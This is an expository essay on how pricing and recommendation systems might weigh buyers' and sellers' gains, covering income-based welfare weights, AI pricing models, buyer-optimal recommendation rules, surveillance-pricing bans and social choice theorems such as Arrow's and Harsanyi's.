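Fifteen former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and editors of its journal had told OMB that most agencies lacked the experience and tools to do this. Acland replies that he managed it with existing surveys and ordinary statistical software. He doesn't know Python, so he had ChatGPT write the program that collected the weather records for the heat analysis.

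Weights remain in official use in Britain. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.3, taken from a review of international evidence. Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same income. They must then show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones. In the ten-buyer market, using 1.3 instead of 1.4 raises the limit on the owners' relative income only from 1.64 to 1.70.

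### Where the inequality aversion comes from

Much of the evidence on inequality aversion comes from how people handle their own money. Someone who pays a lot for insurance shows that a dollar would be worth much more to them after a loss than it is now. Acland cites a recent review of such studies that suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for inequality aversion.

In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi objects that this evidence doesn't support comparisons between people. If a utility function u(y) explains someone's choices, so does a + b·u(y) for any positive b. Doubling b doubles the weight that the person should get but leaves their choices unchanged. Two people with the same income could therefore make identical insurance decisions even if one got twice as much wellbeing from every dollar.

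This objection is correct, but it also applies to equal weights. If an extra dollar is worth less to each person as they get richer, then counting a rich person's dollar the same as a poor person's requires b to be higher for the rich by just enough to offset the decline, which nobody has shown. A designer who knows nothing about who gets more from a dollar has better reason to assume the same b for everyone.

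Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that every method of estimating weights needs strong assumptions because there is no objective way to compare wellbeing between people, so someone must choose the weights by judgment. Among people with the same income, he expects older people to get smaller weights, partly because they have fewer years left to live. A formula that uses only income ignores age. Many designers would prefer that, but leaving age out is also a judgment.

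If the choice of weights is a judgment, the public could make it. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports an August 2025 YouGov survey of a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. Respondents rated the importance of raising someone by one point on the standard 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale. The survey set the rise from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave each higher step a rating from 0 to 100. The median rating fell steadily, to 80 for a rise from 4 to 5, 50 for a rise from 8 to 9 and 49 for a rise from 9 to 10. A formula like the one for income fits these answers with an inequality aversion of 0.48.

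The 1.4 in the income formula measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as a person's income rises. The survey's 0.48 applies to units of utility and measures how much less the public values an improvement of a given size when the person is already satisfied. The 0.48 therefore should not replace the 1.4 in the formula, and a designer who accepted both would multiply the two weights. If two applicants have the same income but rate their lives at 4 and 8, the income formula treats them alike, while the survey's median answers give the less satisfied applicant 1.6 times the weight.

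A fifth of respondents said the survey questions made no sense to them at all. Their answers imply an aversion of about −0.1, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense, so Layard and Oparina think the estimate of 0.48 may be too low. But the rating scale pushes the estimate up, because it stopped at 100 and nobody could rate a higher step as more important than the step from 2 to 3.

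Surveys about income itself disagree much more. When researchers ask people whether they approve of taking money from someone rich to give some of it to someone poorer, the answers imply an aversion of 0.1 to 0.5. When they ask people to choose between a richer, less equal society and a poorer, more equal one, the estimates run from 1 to over 3. These surveys therefore don't yet give a designer a single value to use. With an aversion of 0.5, a designer would accept perfect discrimination even if the seller's owners earned three times as much as the top buyers, but with an aversion of 3, the designer would reject it if the owners earned a third more.

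### Weights that depend on more than income

People also disagree about which facts should affect a weight. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed choosing each person's weight directly to match society's ideas of fairness, rather than deriving it from a utility function. The weight could depend on how much tax a person already pays, or on whether a low income results from disability, bad luck or a preference for working less. A tax system is then optimal when no small budget-neutral change produces a positive weighted gain.

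Generalized weights would let the designer of a drug-pricing system favor the sickest buyers even if they earn as much as everyone else. But the resulting judgments may be inconsistent because the weights don't come from a single welfare function. A series of small reforms that each show a weighted gain can lead back to the starting point, much as the compensation test can approve a change and then its reversal. A system that improves prices step by step could repeat the same cycle of changes indefinitely.

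The right degree of aversion to inequality may also depend on circumstances. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in an emergency they may switch to those most likely to survive. Suppose one patient has a 20 percent chance of survival, another has a 40 percent chance, and the only ventilator would double either one's chance. Giving it to the stronger patient saves more lives on average, but giving it to the weaker one helps the patient who is worse off.

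Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, built welfare functions that become more utilitarian as society's welfare falls and more Rawlsian as it rises. They showed that a simple switch at a threshold can contradict itself. When welfare is below the threshold, the utilitarian choice may lift it above, where the Rawlsian rule should have applied. Emergency software that switched rules with a simple "if" statement would have this problem. They solve it by requiring the welfare level used to pick the rule to match the level that the rule produces.

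### Wasteful transfers and the value of a life

Viscusi reviewed the draft of Circular A-4 for OMB and recommended dropping the weights. Like Blomquist, he wanted agencies to keep the main comparison unweighted and report the effects on a standard set of income groups alongside it. The reasoning is the same as in the tax argument. Suppose a flood wall would cost taxpayers on the median income $20,000 and prevent $10,000 of damage to a household on half the median. The weighted benefit is $26,400, so the wall passes. But if the taxpayers instead gave the household $15,000 in cash, both would be $5,000 better off than with the wall.

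The example is convincing when somebody can make the payment. An agency that builds flood walls usually can't send cheques, and neither can a pricing program. If the household would get nothing in place of the wall, it is worse off without it. A partial answer is to cap the weights at the cost of redistributing money by other means. If the government can deliver a dollar to a poor household at a cost of $1.50 to taxpayers, including the loss from work that higher taxes discourage, a program that costs $2 per dollar delivered is a bad way to help, however poor the household is. This cap makes sense only if the government would actually deliver the dollar.

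Viscusi's other main concern was the value of reducing people's risk of death. US agencies base this value on what people would pay for a little more safety, but they apply the same average to everyone. If willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, as the Department of Transportation assumes, this average is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of earnings would pay and 1.4 times what those at the 25th percentile would. Agencies therefore already favor poorer people when they value lives, and Viscusi faulted the draft for ignoring this.

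Applying income weights on top of a uniform value per life would make saving a person on half the median income count for 2.64 times the usual amount, and saving a person on four times the median count for a seventh of it. OMB's final version told agencies not to do this, on the grounds that willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate, 1.4, at which the value of a dollar falls, so the two effects cancel and every life has the same value. The effects cancel only if the rates match. If willingness to pay rises only in proportion to income, weighting each person's own willingness to pay makes the poorer person's life worth 1.32 times the median person's, and the richer person's 0.57 times.

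Most people would reject both numbers. They would also reject the unweighted alternative, which values the poorer person's life at half the median person's and the richer person's at four times as much. A system that allocates medical care should therefore count lives or years of life directly, and use income weights only for gains and losses of money.

### What a socially minded AI company should charge

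Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, applied weights to the price of AI itself. (Restrepo belongs to the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic.) They imagine a company with a monopoly on an AI system that can do a particular job, and ask what it should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. Let P be the price, C the cost of supplying one more unit, and E the demand elasticity, meaning the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The company should set its price so that

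(P − C)/P = M/E.

A company that wants only profit sets M = 1, which is a standard result known as Lerner's rule. A company that wants only the largest total surplus sets M = 0 and charges what the system costs to run. In between,

M = 1 − μ + D + S.

Here μ is the average value the company puts on a dollar to households when a dollar of profit counts as 1. D, the distributional term, raises the price if the AI competes mainly with poor workers, whose wages it would push down, and lowers the price if the AI competes mainly with rich ones. S raises the price to protect workers of all kinds from sudden wage losses.

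Lehr and Restrepo calculated prices for AI in 525 US occupations, assuming it could do each job at half the cost of a worker. At launch, a company that wants only profit would charge about 32 percent above cost. One that also counts each dollar of households' gains as worth 50 cents of profit would charge about 15 percent above cost. Adding distributional weights hardly changes this markup, which rises by 0.1 percentage points for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and falls by one point for AI that replaces the highest-paid.

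This is partly because low-paid workers often don't live in poor households. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid 5 percent of workers by occupation, but the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings for AI to reduce. Acland found something similar for teachers in Head Start, the US preschool program for poor children. They earn little, but many live with people who earn much more, and their average weight was only 0.71. The amount of AI that customers buy also matters, because the gain from a lower price grows with it, while the harm to wages does not grow in the same way.

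The choice of weights is another part of the explanation. Lehr and Restrepo took theirs from estimates of the priorities implied by the US tax system, which give a dollar at the bottom of the income distribution only about 1.6 times the weight of a dollar at the top. An aversion of 1.4 gives a dollar at half the median 18 times the weight of a dollar at four times the median. But when they made the distributional weights ten times as strong, the markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers rose by only about one percentage point, so the finding that distribution matters little for these prices looks fairly robust.

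Concern about sudden wage losses has a much larger effect. A company that gives weight to profit, households' gains, distribution and stable wages would at first charge 33 percent above cost for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 percent above cost for AI that replaces high-paid ones. As workers move to other jobs, both markups would approach 20 percent. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded company with a lot of market power should mostly avoid using that power, except perhaps at the very beginning.

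The company in this model still favors its investors, because it values a dollar of profit as much as two dollars to an average household. A government that used the weights in Circular A-4 would usually value a dollar to rich investors less than a dollar to an average household. Then μ would be greater than 1 and, leaving aside the other terms, the formula would set the price of AI below cost. Lehr and Restrepo exclude this case by assumption, which is reasonable for a company that has to survive.

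### Putting weights into the objective

A designer who accepts weights can add them to the earlier objective. With wᵢ as the weight of buyer i and wₛ as the average weight of the seller's owners, it becomes

W = Σ qᵢ[wᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) + wₛ(pᵢ − c)].

The price no longer cancels out, because each dollar added to a buyer's price changes W by wₛ − wᵢ, as long as the person still buys. So the system will lower prices for buyers who are poorer than the owners and raise them for buyers who are richer, up to the most each will pay. In the ten-buyer market, if every buyer is poorer than the owners, a price of zero beats every other outcome in the earlier table.

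A price below zero would raise W even further, because nothing in W stops the system from paying people to take the good. The designer has to add a limit, such as a requirement that revenue cover costs. The weights measure the value of one more dollar at a person's present income, so the system must recalculate them if its decisions add up to a noticeable share of anyone's budget. If it charges people more as they earn more, it discourages work in the way Kaplow and Shavell describe.

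A system that weights gains by income needs to know people's incomes, while one that maximizes total surplus does not. Acland recommends using income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size, because income before taxes makes poor households look poorer than they are and rich ones richer. A system that knows only a neighborhood's average income will give its residents too little weight overall when their incomes differ. If half of the residents earn 0.5 times the median and half earn 1.5 times, their average income gives a weight of 1, but with an aversion of 1.4 the average of their individual weights is 1.6.

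The formula gives very large weights to people with almost no income. Acland worries that these people could outweigh everyone else, so he limits weights to between 0.2 and 5, a range he admits is arbitrary. These limits may be harmless for a retailer, but they could defeat the purpose of weighting for a relief agency. At an aversion of 1.4, everyone below about a third of the median income would get the same weight of 5. If all the applicants are that poor, the system would rank them by willingness to pay, as if it had no weights. The agency should set limits that suit the people it serves.

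Because the inequality aversion is a judgment, the system should also show how much its recommendation depends on it. The UK government asks analysts for "switching values", the values at which an assumption would reverse a recommendation. In the ten-buyer market, if the owners earn twice as much as the top buyers, the switching value is an aversion of exactly 1. The system should recommend perfect discrimination over the uniform price if the aversion is below 1, and the uniform price if it is above 1.

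## The case for protecting the buyer's share

Income weights protect buyers only when buyers are poorer than the seller's owners. Some critics of personalized pricing think a seller with market power shouldn't keep everything that power lets it take, regardless of either side's income. They disagree about whether to count buyers' gains for more than profit, split the gain from each trade equally, or charge everyone the same price.

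### Counting buyers' dollars for more

Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union mostly judge mergers by their effect on customers. A merger that would raise the firms' profits by $10 million and cost their customers $4 million increases total surplus but fails this consumer-surplus standard. Cost savings help the firms' case only if customers benefit from them, usually through lower prices.

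Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, use an objective that includes both standards:

W = α × consumer surplus + (1 − α) × producer surplus.

The parameter α runs from 0 to 1. W ranks outcomes as total surplus does when α is one half, and counts only buyers' gains when α is 1. Between those two values, a buyer's dollar counts α/(1 − α) times as much as a seller's, or twice as much when α is two thirds.

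In the ten-buyer market, perfect price discrimination gives a W of 20(1 − α), and the uniform price of 2 gives 3α + 14(1 − α). Perfect discrimination is better only if α is below two thirds. Unlike a distributional weight, α depends on whether a person is buying or selling, so the system needs no income data. However, α also gives rich and poor buyers the same weight.

### Recommending products so as to lower prices

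Ichihashi and Smolin worked out how a recommendation algorithm should behave if only the buyer's surplus counts. In their basic model, the buyer hears about a product only if the algorithm recommends it. The recommendation can depend on the price and on what the product is worth to the buyer, but not on the cost, which only the seller knows. The seller knows the algorithm's rule when setting the price.

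The obvious rule, recommending anything worth more than its price, is best for the buyer once the price is fixed, but it lets the seller charge as much as an ordinary monopolist. If the algorithm knew the seller's cost, it could recommend the product only at a price equal to that cost, and the buyer would keep the whole gain. But if the true cost were a cent higher than the algorithm assumed, the seller would lose money at that price and trade would stop.

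When the algorithm doesn't know the seller's cost, it has to reward low prices without ruling out every high one. Suppose the product's value and its cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The best rule for the buyer is to recommend the product if its price is no more than $25 plus a quarter of its value. Every seller that still trades charges $25 less than it would if the algorithm recommended the product whenever its value was at least its price.

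| Seller's cost | Price under the obvious rule | Lowest value that leads to a sale | Price under the buyer's rule | Lowest value that leads to a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $55 | $55 | $30 | $20 |
| $20 | $60 | $60 | $35 | $40 |
| $40 | $70 | $70 | $45 | $80 |
| $60 | $80 | $80 | no sales | no sales |

The buyer's rule gives up some valuable trades. For example, when a product costs the seller $40, is priced at $45 and is worth $75 to the buyer, the trade would create $35 of surplus, but the algorithm does not recommend it. Doing so would give sellers with lower costs more reason to charge $45 too. The algorithm also deliberately recommends some products that are worth less to the buyer than their price. A buyer who values a product at $20 may get a recommendation to pay $30 for it, because the extra sale rewards the seller for a low price. Buyers still benefit on average from following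 the recommendations, since a recommended product in this example is worth twice its price on average.

Averaged over all values and costs, total surplus is $12.50 per potential trade under either rule, but the buyer's part doubles from $4.17 to $8.33 and the seller's falls from $8.33 to $4.17. Trade could create at most $16.67. Ichihashi and Smolin show that an algorithm with α at or below one half would achieve that maximum, but the seller would keep all of it. As α rises above one half, the algorithm gives up more trades. In the example, it allows a sale only if the value is at least 1.5 times the cost when α is two thirds, and at least twice the cost when α is 1.

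If the seller uses information about each buyer to personalize prices, and this algorithm adjusts its rule to match, average prices, profits and buyers' total surplus all stay the same. When the seller sorts buyers into finer bands by how much they value the product, surplus shifts from those who value it most to those who value it least. An algorithm that followed the obvious rule would lose all of the buyers' surplus to a seller who knew each buyer's willingness to pay.

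### Splitting each gain equally

If a buyer would pay up to v for something that costs c to supply, an equal split of the surplus sets the price at (v + c)/2. Symmetric Nash bargaining gives the same price. It picks the price p that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, (v − p)(p − c), assuming that neither side gets anything without a deal. The gains add up to v − c, so their product is largest when they are equal. In *Progressive Pricing*, Coker and Izaret (2020) of the Boston Consulting Group make a similar proposal, that sellers charge each customer a share of willingness to pay, such as half.

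In the ten-buyer market, splitting the surplus equally means prices of 0.50, 1 and 1.50. Every buyer is better off than at the uniform price of 2, and together they keep 10. The seller also gets 10, but it earned 14 at the uniform price, so it would refuse the split.

The result would be different if the two sides bargained over the whole market with the uniform price as their fallback. At that price the seller gets 14 and the buyers get 3, so an agreement can add only the 3 that is otherwise deadweight loss. Splitting that gain equally gives the seller 15.50 and the buyers 4.50. An equal split therefore depends on what each side would get without an agreement.

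A seller gains from splitting the surplus from every trade equally with the buyer only if its best uniform price captures less than half of the total surplus. In the ten-buyer market, that price captures 14 out of 20. If the top three buyers were willing to pay 4, 5 and 12 instead of 3 each, the best uniform price would still be 2 and still earn 14, but the total surplus would be 32. An equal split would then earn the seller 16, and the keenest buyer would pay 6 instead of 2.

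Demand in this altered market is what economists call heavy-tailed, meaning that a few buyers would pay vastly more than the rest. The blog post *On the unequal distribution of consumer surplus* simulated 10,000 customers and found that when willingness to pay was as unequal as wealth, an equal split earned the seller two to three times as much as the best uniform price. When buyers were much alike, the equal split reduced the seller's profit by about 30 percent.

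The post argues that the heavy-tailed case is realistic, because if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, people who would benefit equally from a good would all pay the same fraction of their wealth for it. This pattern seems unlikely for most shopping, since nobody will pay one shop much more than a rival charges for something similar, but it is more plausible for unique goods. The scheme is also easy to cheat. At one realistic level of inequality, it stopped being profitable once about 60 percent of buyers, chosen at random, pretended to value the good at barely more than its cost. When the richest buyers were the ones pretending, 8 percent was enough.

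### Equal prices for buyers as equals

Many people object to stores charging different customers different prices, even when they would pay less themselves. In a 2005 survey that Coker and Izaret cite, 87 percent of respondents disagreed that an online store may charge people different prices for the same product in the same hour, and 72 percent disapproved of a store giving them lower prices than other people to keep their business.

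*Big Data and Personalized Pricing* (Steinberg 2019) defends this intuition but grants that personalized prices can reduce inequality. Suppose a gallon of milk costs $5, and Bill would pay up to $20 for it and Alex up to $4. Bill buys the milk and keeps a surplus of $15, while Alex goes without. With personalized prices, both get milk, and Bill, who may be willing to pay more only because he is richer, loses his advantage.

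Steinberg's objection to personalized pricing is about buyers' standing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality is partly a matter of how people relate to one another, not only what they have. Buyers who all face one price have the same access to the market and can go elsewhere if they don't like the price. A buyer who faces a perfectly personalized price must either leave or pay the most they are willing to. If every seller prices this way, shopping around is useless and buyers never gain from a purchase, which defeats much of the purpose of markets.

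The last step assumes that sellers don't undercut each other. Steinberg says that firms with market power have little reason to, but a shop that asks Bill for $20 would lose him to a similar shop that asks for $19. The argument is stronger when the seller is a monopolist. It is weak against an equal split, because that leaves every buyer half of the gain.

In the draft paper *The Case Against Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, Ceballos proposes equal prices as a default with two exceptions. Sellers may offer discounts to groups that are especially needy or deserving, such as students or veterans. They may also charge more to customers who cost more to serve, unless that would be unfair, as when an insurer raises the premiums of people who fall ill.

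Much of the argument concerns what pricing algorithms learn. In 2012 the office supplier Staples tended to charge more in poorer areas, apparently because its prices depended on how far away a rival's store was. Algorithms might also learn to inflate willingness to pay. A buyer may sign up for an expensive gym membership expecting to go every week and then go once a month. If the gym charged the most she would pay when she signed up, her true surplus would be negative, whereas in the standard account of perfect price discrimination it would be zero.

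One objection is that anyone who accepts discounts for needy groups should prefer discounts for needy individuals. Ceballos replies that a student discount requires one fact, which the student chooses to show, while a personalized discount requires a file on everyone. The case for equal prices would be weaker if companies priced by need, but they have little reason to do so when other methods earn more.

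Afrouzi's draft *Against Data Driven Price Discrimination* (2026) objects to setting prices from people's online behavior, though it doesn't ask for equal prices and accepts student discounts. Someone who looks up Czechia on a map can't know whether the search will raise the price of a flight, or of something unrelated, so it becomes rational to think twice before doing anything online. Afrouzi considers this a loss of freedom even for people who save money overall. Splitting the surplus equally between buyer and seller wouldn't prevent that loss, because the price would still depend on what the seller had inferred. Sellers could prevent it by basing prices only on what customers chose to tell them.

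### What the law says in late 2026

Grochowski points out in *Algorithmic Price Fairness* that US contract and consumer law have never recognized a general right to identical prices. Lawmakers have started to create a limited one. Since November 2025, New York State has required sellers to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but this disclosure doesn't change what they pay.

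On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban "surveillance pricing", the critics' name for personalized pricing. The ban covers shops as well as websites (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*), and the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. The bill was awaiting his signature on November 17 (Marketplace, 2026, *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction*).

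Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle enacted a similar ban in October and that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland also have bans. New York's state legislature passed one in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has so far only sought information. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

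Lawmakers are acting on limited evidence. A retail analyst told Marketplace that the practice is growing but not widespread among mainstream retailers. The New York council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. If that is true, the app was exploiting need, since a low battery does not indicate a person's income.

In the ten-buyer market, a ban would protect the top three buyers' surplus but leave the bottom three without the good. But New York City's bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, including those for students and veterans. If the bottom three were students, the seller could legally offer them a student price of 1, and everyone would get the good.

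### Shareholders, investment and keen buyers

Some shareholders are poorer than the customers of the companies they own. If a fund that pays nurses' pensions owned a luxury hotel, an α above one half would count a dollar to a nurse for less than a dollar to a hotel guest. Acland estimates that the average weight on US company owners' dollars is close to that of a median household, which also makes it hard to assume that profit goes mainly to the rich. A designer who knows the incomes on both sides should use weights based on income instead of α.

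A better defense of α is that sellers can protect their own interests. The seller sets the price, and each buyer can only accept it or leave, so a regulator who gives more weight to buyers' gains may be correcting an imbalance. This argument supports α more as a standard for regulators than as the objective for a seller's own software.

Protecting buyers may also keep some products from being offered. Afrouzi gives the example of public transit, which costs a lot to build and little to run. There may be no single fare that covers the cost, even if the system is worth building. Suppose entering the ten-buyer market costs a seller 15. The best uniform price earns 14, so nobody enters and the buyers lose the 3 they would have kept. An equal split would give the seller only 10. But a price of 1 for the bottom three and 2 for everyone else earns 17, which covers the cost and still leaves 3 for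 the top buyers.

So the investment objection is strong against equal prices and weaker against protecting consumer surplus. Supporters of a consumer-surplus standard can count the surplus from future products as well as existing ones, and would then allow profits that pay for investment. This is difficult in practice because someone has to estimate how much investment a given loss of profit would prevent.

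Uniform prices also give the most surplus to the buyers who would pay the most, such as the top three in the ten-buyer market. Coker and Izaret use an example to show why this may be unfair. Alice, a businesswoman, earns $25,000 a month, and Bob, a student, has $2,500. Both subscribe to a business journal, which gives Alice twice as much utility because she needs it for work. Charging Alice $35 and Bob $5, instead of $20 each, brings in the same revenue and raises their combined gain in utility by about 4 percent.

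The improvement depends on Alice being richer. If both had $2,500 a month and Alice simply needed the journal more, charging her $35 and Bob $5 would slightly reduce their combined gain, because the last dollars she gave up would be worth more to her than the dollars he saved were to him. Equal prices protect people who need something badly, but they also protect people who are willing to pay more only because they are rich. An equal split charges the rich more, but it also charges people more when they need something badly. Which problem matters more depends on the product.

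### What a designer would build

The designer of a seller's system could have it maximize Ichihashi and Smolin's weighted sum of consumer and producer surplus, with weight α on consumer surplus, and require revenue to cover all costs, including a normal return on investment. When α is above one half, cutting the price for someone who is already buying raises the sum, so a system that is free to set prices will cut them until revenue just covers costs. The designer's definition of costs then matters far more than the exact value of α.

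Few companies would volunteer for that. A floor is more realistic. The system would maximize profit but have to leave buyers at least as much surplus as they have now. In the ten-buyer market the floor is 3, and the system would charge 1 to the bottom three and 2 to everyone else. The seller's profit would rise from 14 to 17 and no buyer would lose anything. The weakness is that the system calculates consumer surplus from its own estimates of willingness to pay. If those are too high, buyers will appear to be doing better than they are.

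A simpler rule would let the system offer discounts but never charge anyone more than the ordinary price. This requires no estimate of surplus, but it fails if the seller also chooses the ordinary price. The seller could set that price at 3 and "discount" it to 2 and 1, which is perfect price discrimination. The designer should fix the cap at the price from before personalization began, adjusted for changes in cost. Laws that exempt discounts have the same loophole unless regulators check that the full price is real.

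Equal pricing is the easiest to build and audit. The designer leaves personal data out of the inputs, and an inspector can check the result by having two people request a price at the same moment. The price can still change over time as long as it changes for everyone. Ceballos warns that an algorithm that controls only timing could still learn to raise prices when shoppers are tired or stressed.

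A buyer's agent should maximize its user's surplus, which sometimes means refusing a deal the user would gain from. Suppose the user would pay 3 for something that costs the seller nothing. An equal split would set the price at 1.50. If the agent accepts a price of 3 slightly less than half the time, the seller earns less than 1.50 on average by asking for 3, and does better to ask for 1.50. *On the unequal distribution of consumer surplus* notes that the threat to refuse is more credible from software than from a person in a shop.

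The agent needs a reasonable estimate of the seller's cost. If it assumes a cost of zero when the true cost is 2, it will refuse to pay more than 1.50 and lose a trade worth 1. Ichihashi and Smolin's rule is safer because it uses the range of likely costs instead of one guess. Sellers also need to know about the rule and have a reason to respond to it. One shopper's refusals won't change a price that thousands of people pay, so the rule works only for an agent with many users, or against a seller that sets a separate price for each shopper.

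Users have to accept the refusals as well. Someone who asks for headphones and gets no recommendation, when a pair worth $75 to them sells for $45, may reasonably think the agent is broken. Its developer should explain the policy in advance, because sellers have no reason to lower their prices if the agent gives in whenever its user complains.

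## The social choice objection to any single welfare total

Total surplus, weighted surplus and the buyer's share all require adding one person's gains to another's losses. People who hold the fourth position don't think any such sum should decide what a system does. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a joint decision. The best-known theorem in that field proves something narrower than their position, although it looks like a proof of it.

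### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three members of a buyers' cooperative must decide how its software will set prices. Ana ranks a uniform price first, then a student discount, then personalized prices. Ben ranks the discount first, then personalized prices, then the uniform price. Chloe ranks personalized prices first, then the uniform price, then the discount.

Ana and Chloe prefer the uniform price to the discount, Ana and Ben prefer the discount to personalized prices, and Ben and Chloe prefer personalized prices to the uniform price. Each member has a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the cooperative votes first between the uniform price and the discount, and then between the winner and personalized prices, it chooses personalized prices. If it starts with the discount and personalized prices, it chooses the uniform price.

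The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
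- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. Weakening that condition doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's ties may be inconsistent, the only rules that qualify give a veto to each member of some fixed set of people. If everyone has a veto, the group treats any two options as tied whenever people disagree about them. Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking contains only the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, so it similarly leaves options unranked when more than a few people disagree about them.

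Total surplus avoids Arrow's result because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since willingness to pay also depends on what else the money could buy. It also compares people by counting their dollars equally. Arrow ruled out such comparisons because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

### What different comparisons allow

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to this ban on comparing people. In 1970 he showed that the impossibility remains even if we measure how strongly each person feels, as long as nobody may compare those strengths between people.

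Suppose plan X gives Ana a welfare of 5 and Ben 1, while plan Y gives each of them 2. The sum favors X, 6 to 4. If there is no common scale for their welfare, multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 10 only changes the units, like switching from meters to centimeters. But Ben now gets 10 under X and 20 under Y, so the sum favors Y, 22 to 15. The ranking by the worst-off person's welfare also reverses, from favoring Y to favoring X. The product of the two numbers favors X both times, 5 to 4 and then 50 to 40.

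Each welfare function therefore needs its own kind of comparison. The table combines results from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004).

| What is comparable between people | Example | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ben prefers X to Y | Follow one person's preferences |
| Levels of welfare | Ben is worse off than Ana | Help the worst-off person |
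| Gains and losses | Ben gains twice what Ana loses | Add up welfare |
| Position relative to a threshold | Ben is poor and Ana is not | Count the people below the threshold |
| Ratios of welfare | Ben is half as well off as Ana | Add up welfare, with extra weight at low levels |

Blackorby and Bossert report that if both levels and gains of welfare can be compared between people, only two kinds of rule meet a few mild conditions in a society of three or more. The rule must treat everyone alike, approve any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, avoid an extreme preference for inequality, and ignore people whom a decision doesn't affect. One kind of rule adds up welfare, and the other helps the worst-off person, using the next-worst-off to break ties.

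The product is unusual because it requires only a natural zero for each person's welfare, not comparisons between people. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that a weighted product is the only continuous rule of this kind that respects unanimous preferences, as long as nobody's welfare falls below zero. If welfare can fall below zero, the only such rule is dictatorship. Nash bargaining relies on the same property, so the resulting price stays the same if a dollar turns out to matter ten times as much to the buyer.

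Arrow's theorem is therefore a weak argument against welfare totals for anyone willing to compare one person's welfare with another's, as doctors and relief agencies do every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such comparisons are hard to justify if welfare is a feeling that only the person having it can experience, and easier to justify if it consists of resources or of things people manage to do.

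### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. He derived this from two assumptions. The first is that individuals, and whoever judges on society's behalf, deal with risk by maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The second is that when all members of society rank two options the same way, society should too.

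An example shows why other rules fail. One plan gives Ana a utility of 9 and Ben 1, a second gives Ana 1 and Ben 9, and a third gives each of them 4. A planner who multiplies utilities scores the first two plans at 9 and the third at 16. A coin toss between the first two also scores 9, since the planner gets 9 however the coin lands, so the planner chooses the third plan. But the toss gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 5 each, and both of them would rather have that than a certain 4. A planner who cares only about the worst-off person makes the same choice and overrides the same unanimous preference. (An egalitarian can reply that once the coin has landed, one of the two will be at 1, and everyone knows this beforehand.)

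Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's sum may not measure well-being. They are derived from people's choices between gambles, and a cautious person's utility could be, say, the square root of their well-being. Suppose two such people have well-being of 81 and 1, and so utilities of 9 and 1. Giving each a well-being of 36, and so a utility of 6, would raise total utility from 10 to 12 but lower total well-being from 82 to 72. The change would be an improvement by Harsanyi's sum, but a utilitarian who adds up well-being would reject it. Weymark, who had earlier formalized this criticism, revisits it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning independent of these utilities.

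Either way, a designer who accepts all the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem learns that the objective is a weighted sum of utilities, but still has to choose the weights, which set how much each person counts.

### Rights and what people can do

Sen had two further objections that would hold even if everyone agreed on how to compare welfare. The first is that a welfare total ignores rights. He imagined a prude and a libertine with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

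If a prude and a libertine each decide for themselves whether to read a book, the prude leaves it alone and the libertine reads it. But both would prefer that the prude read it instead. A rule that always follows unanimous preferences therefore can't also guarantee each person control over even one private matter, a result known as the liberal paradox.

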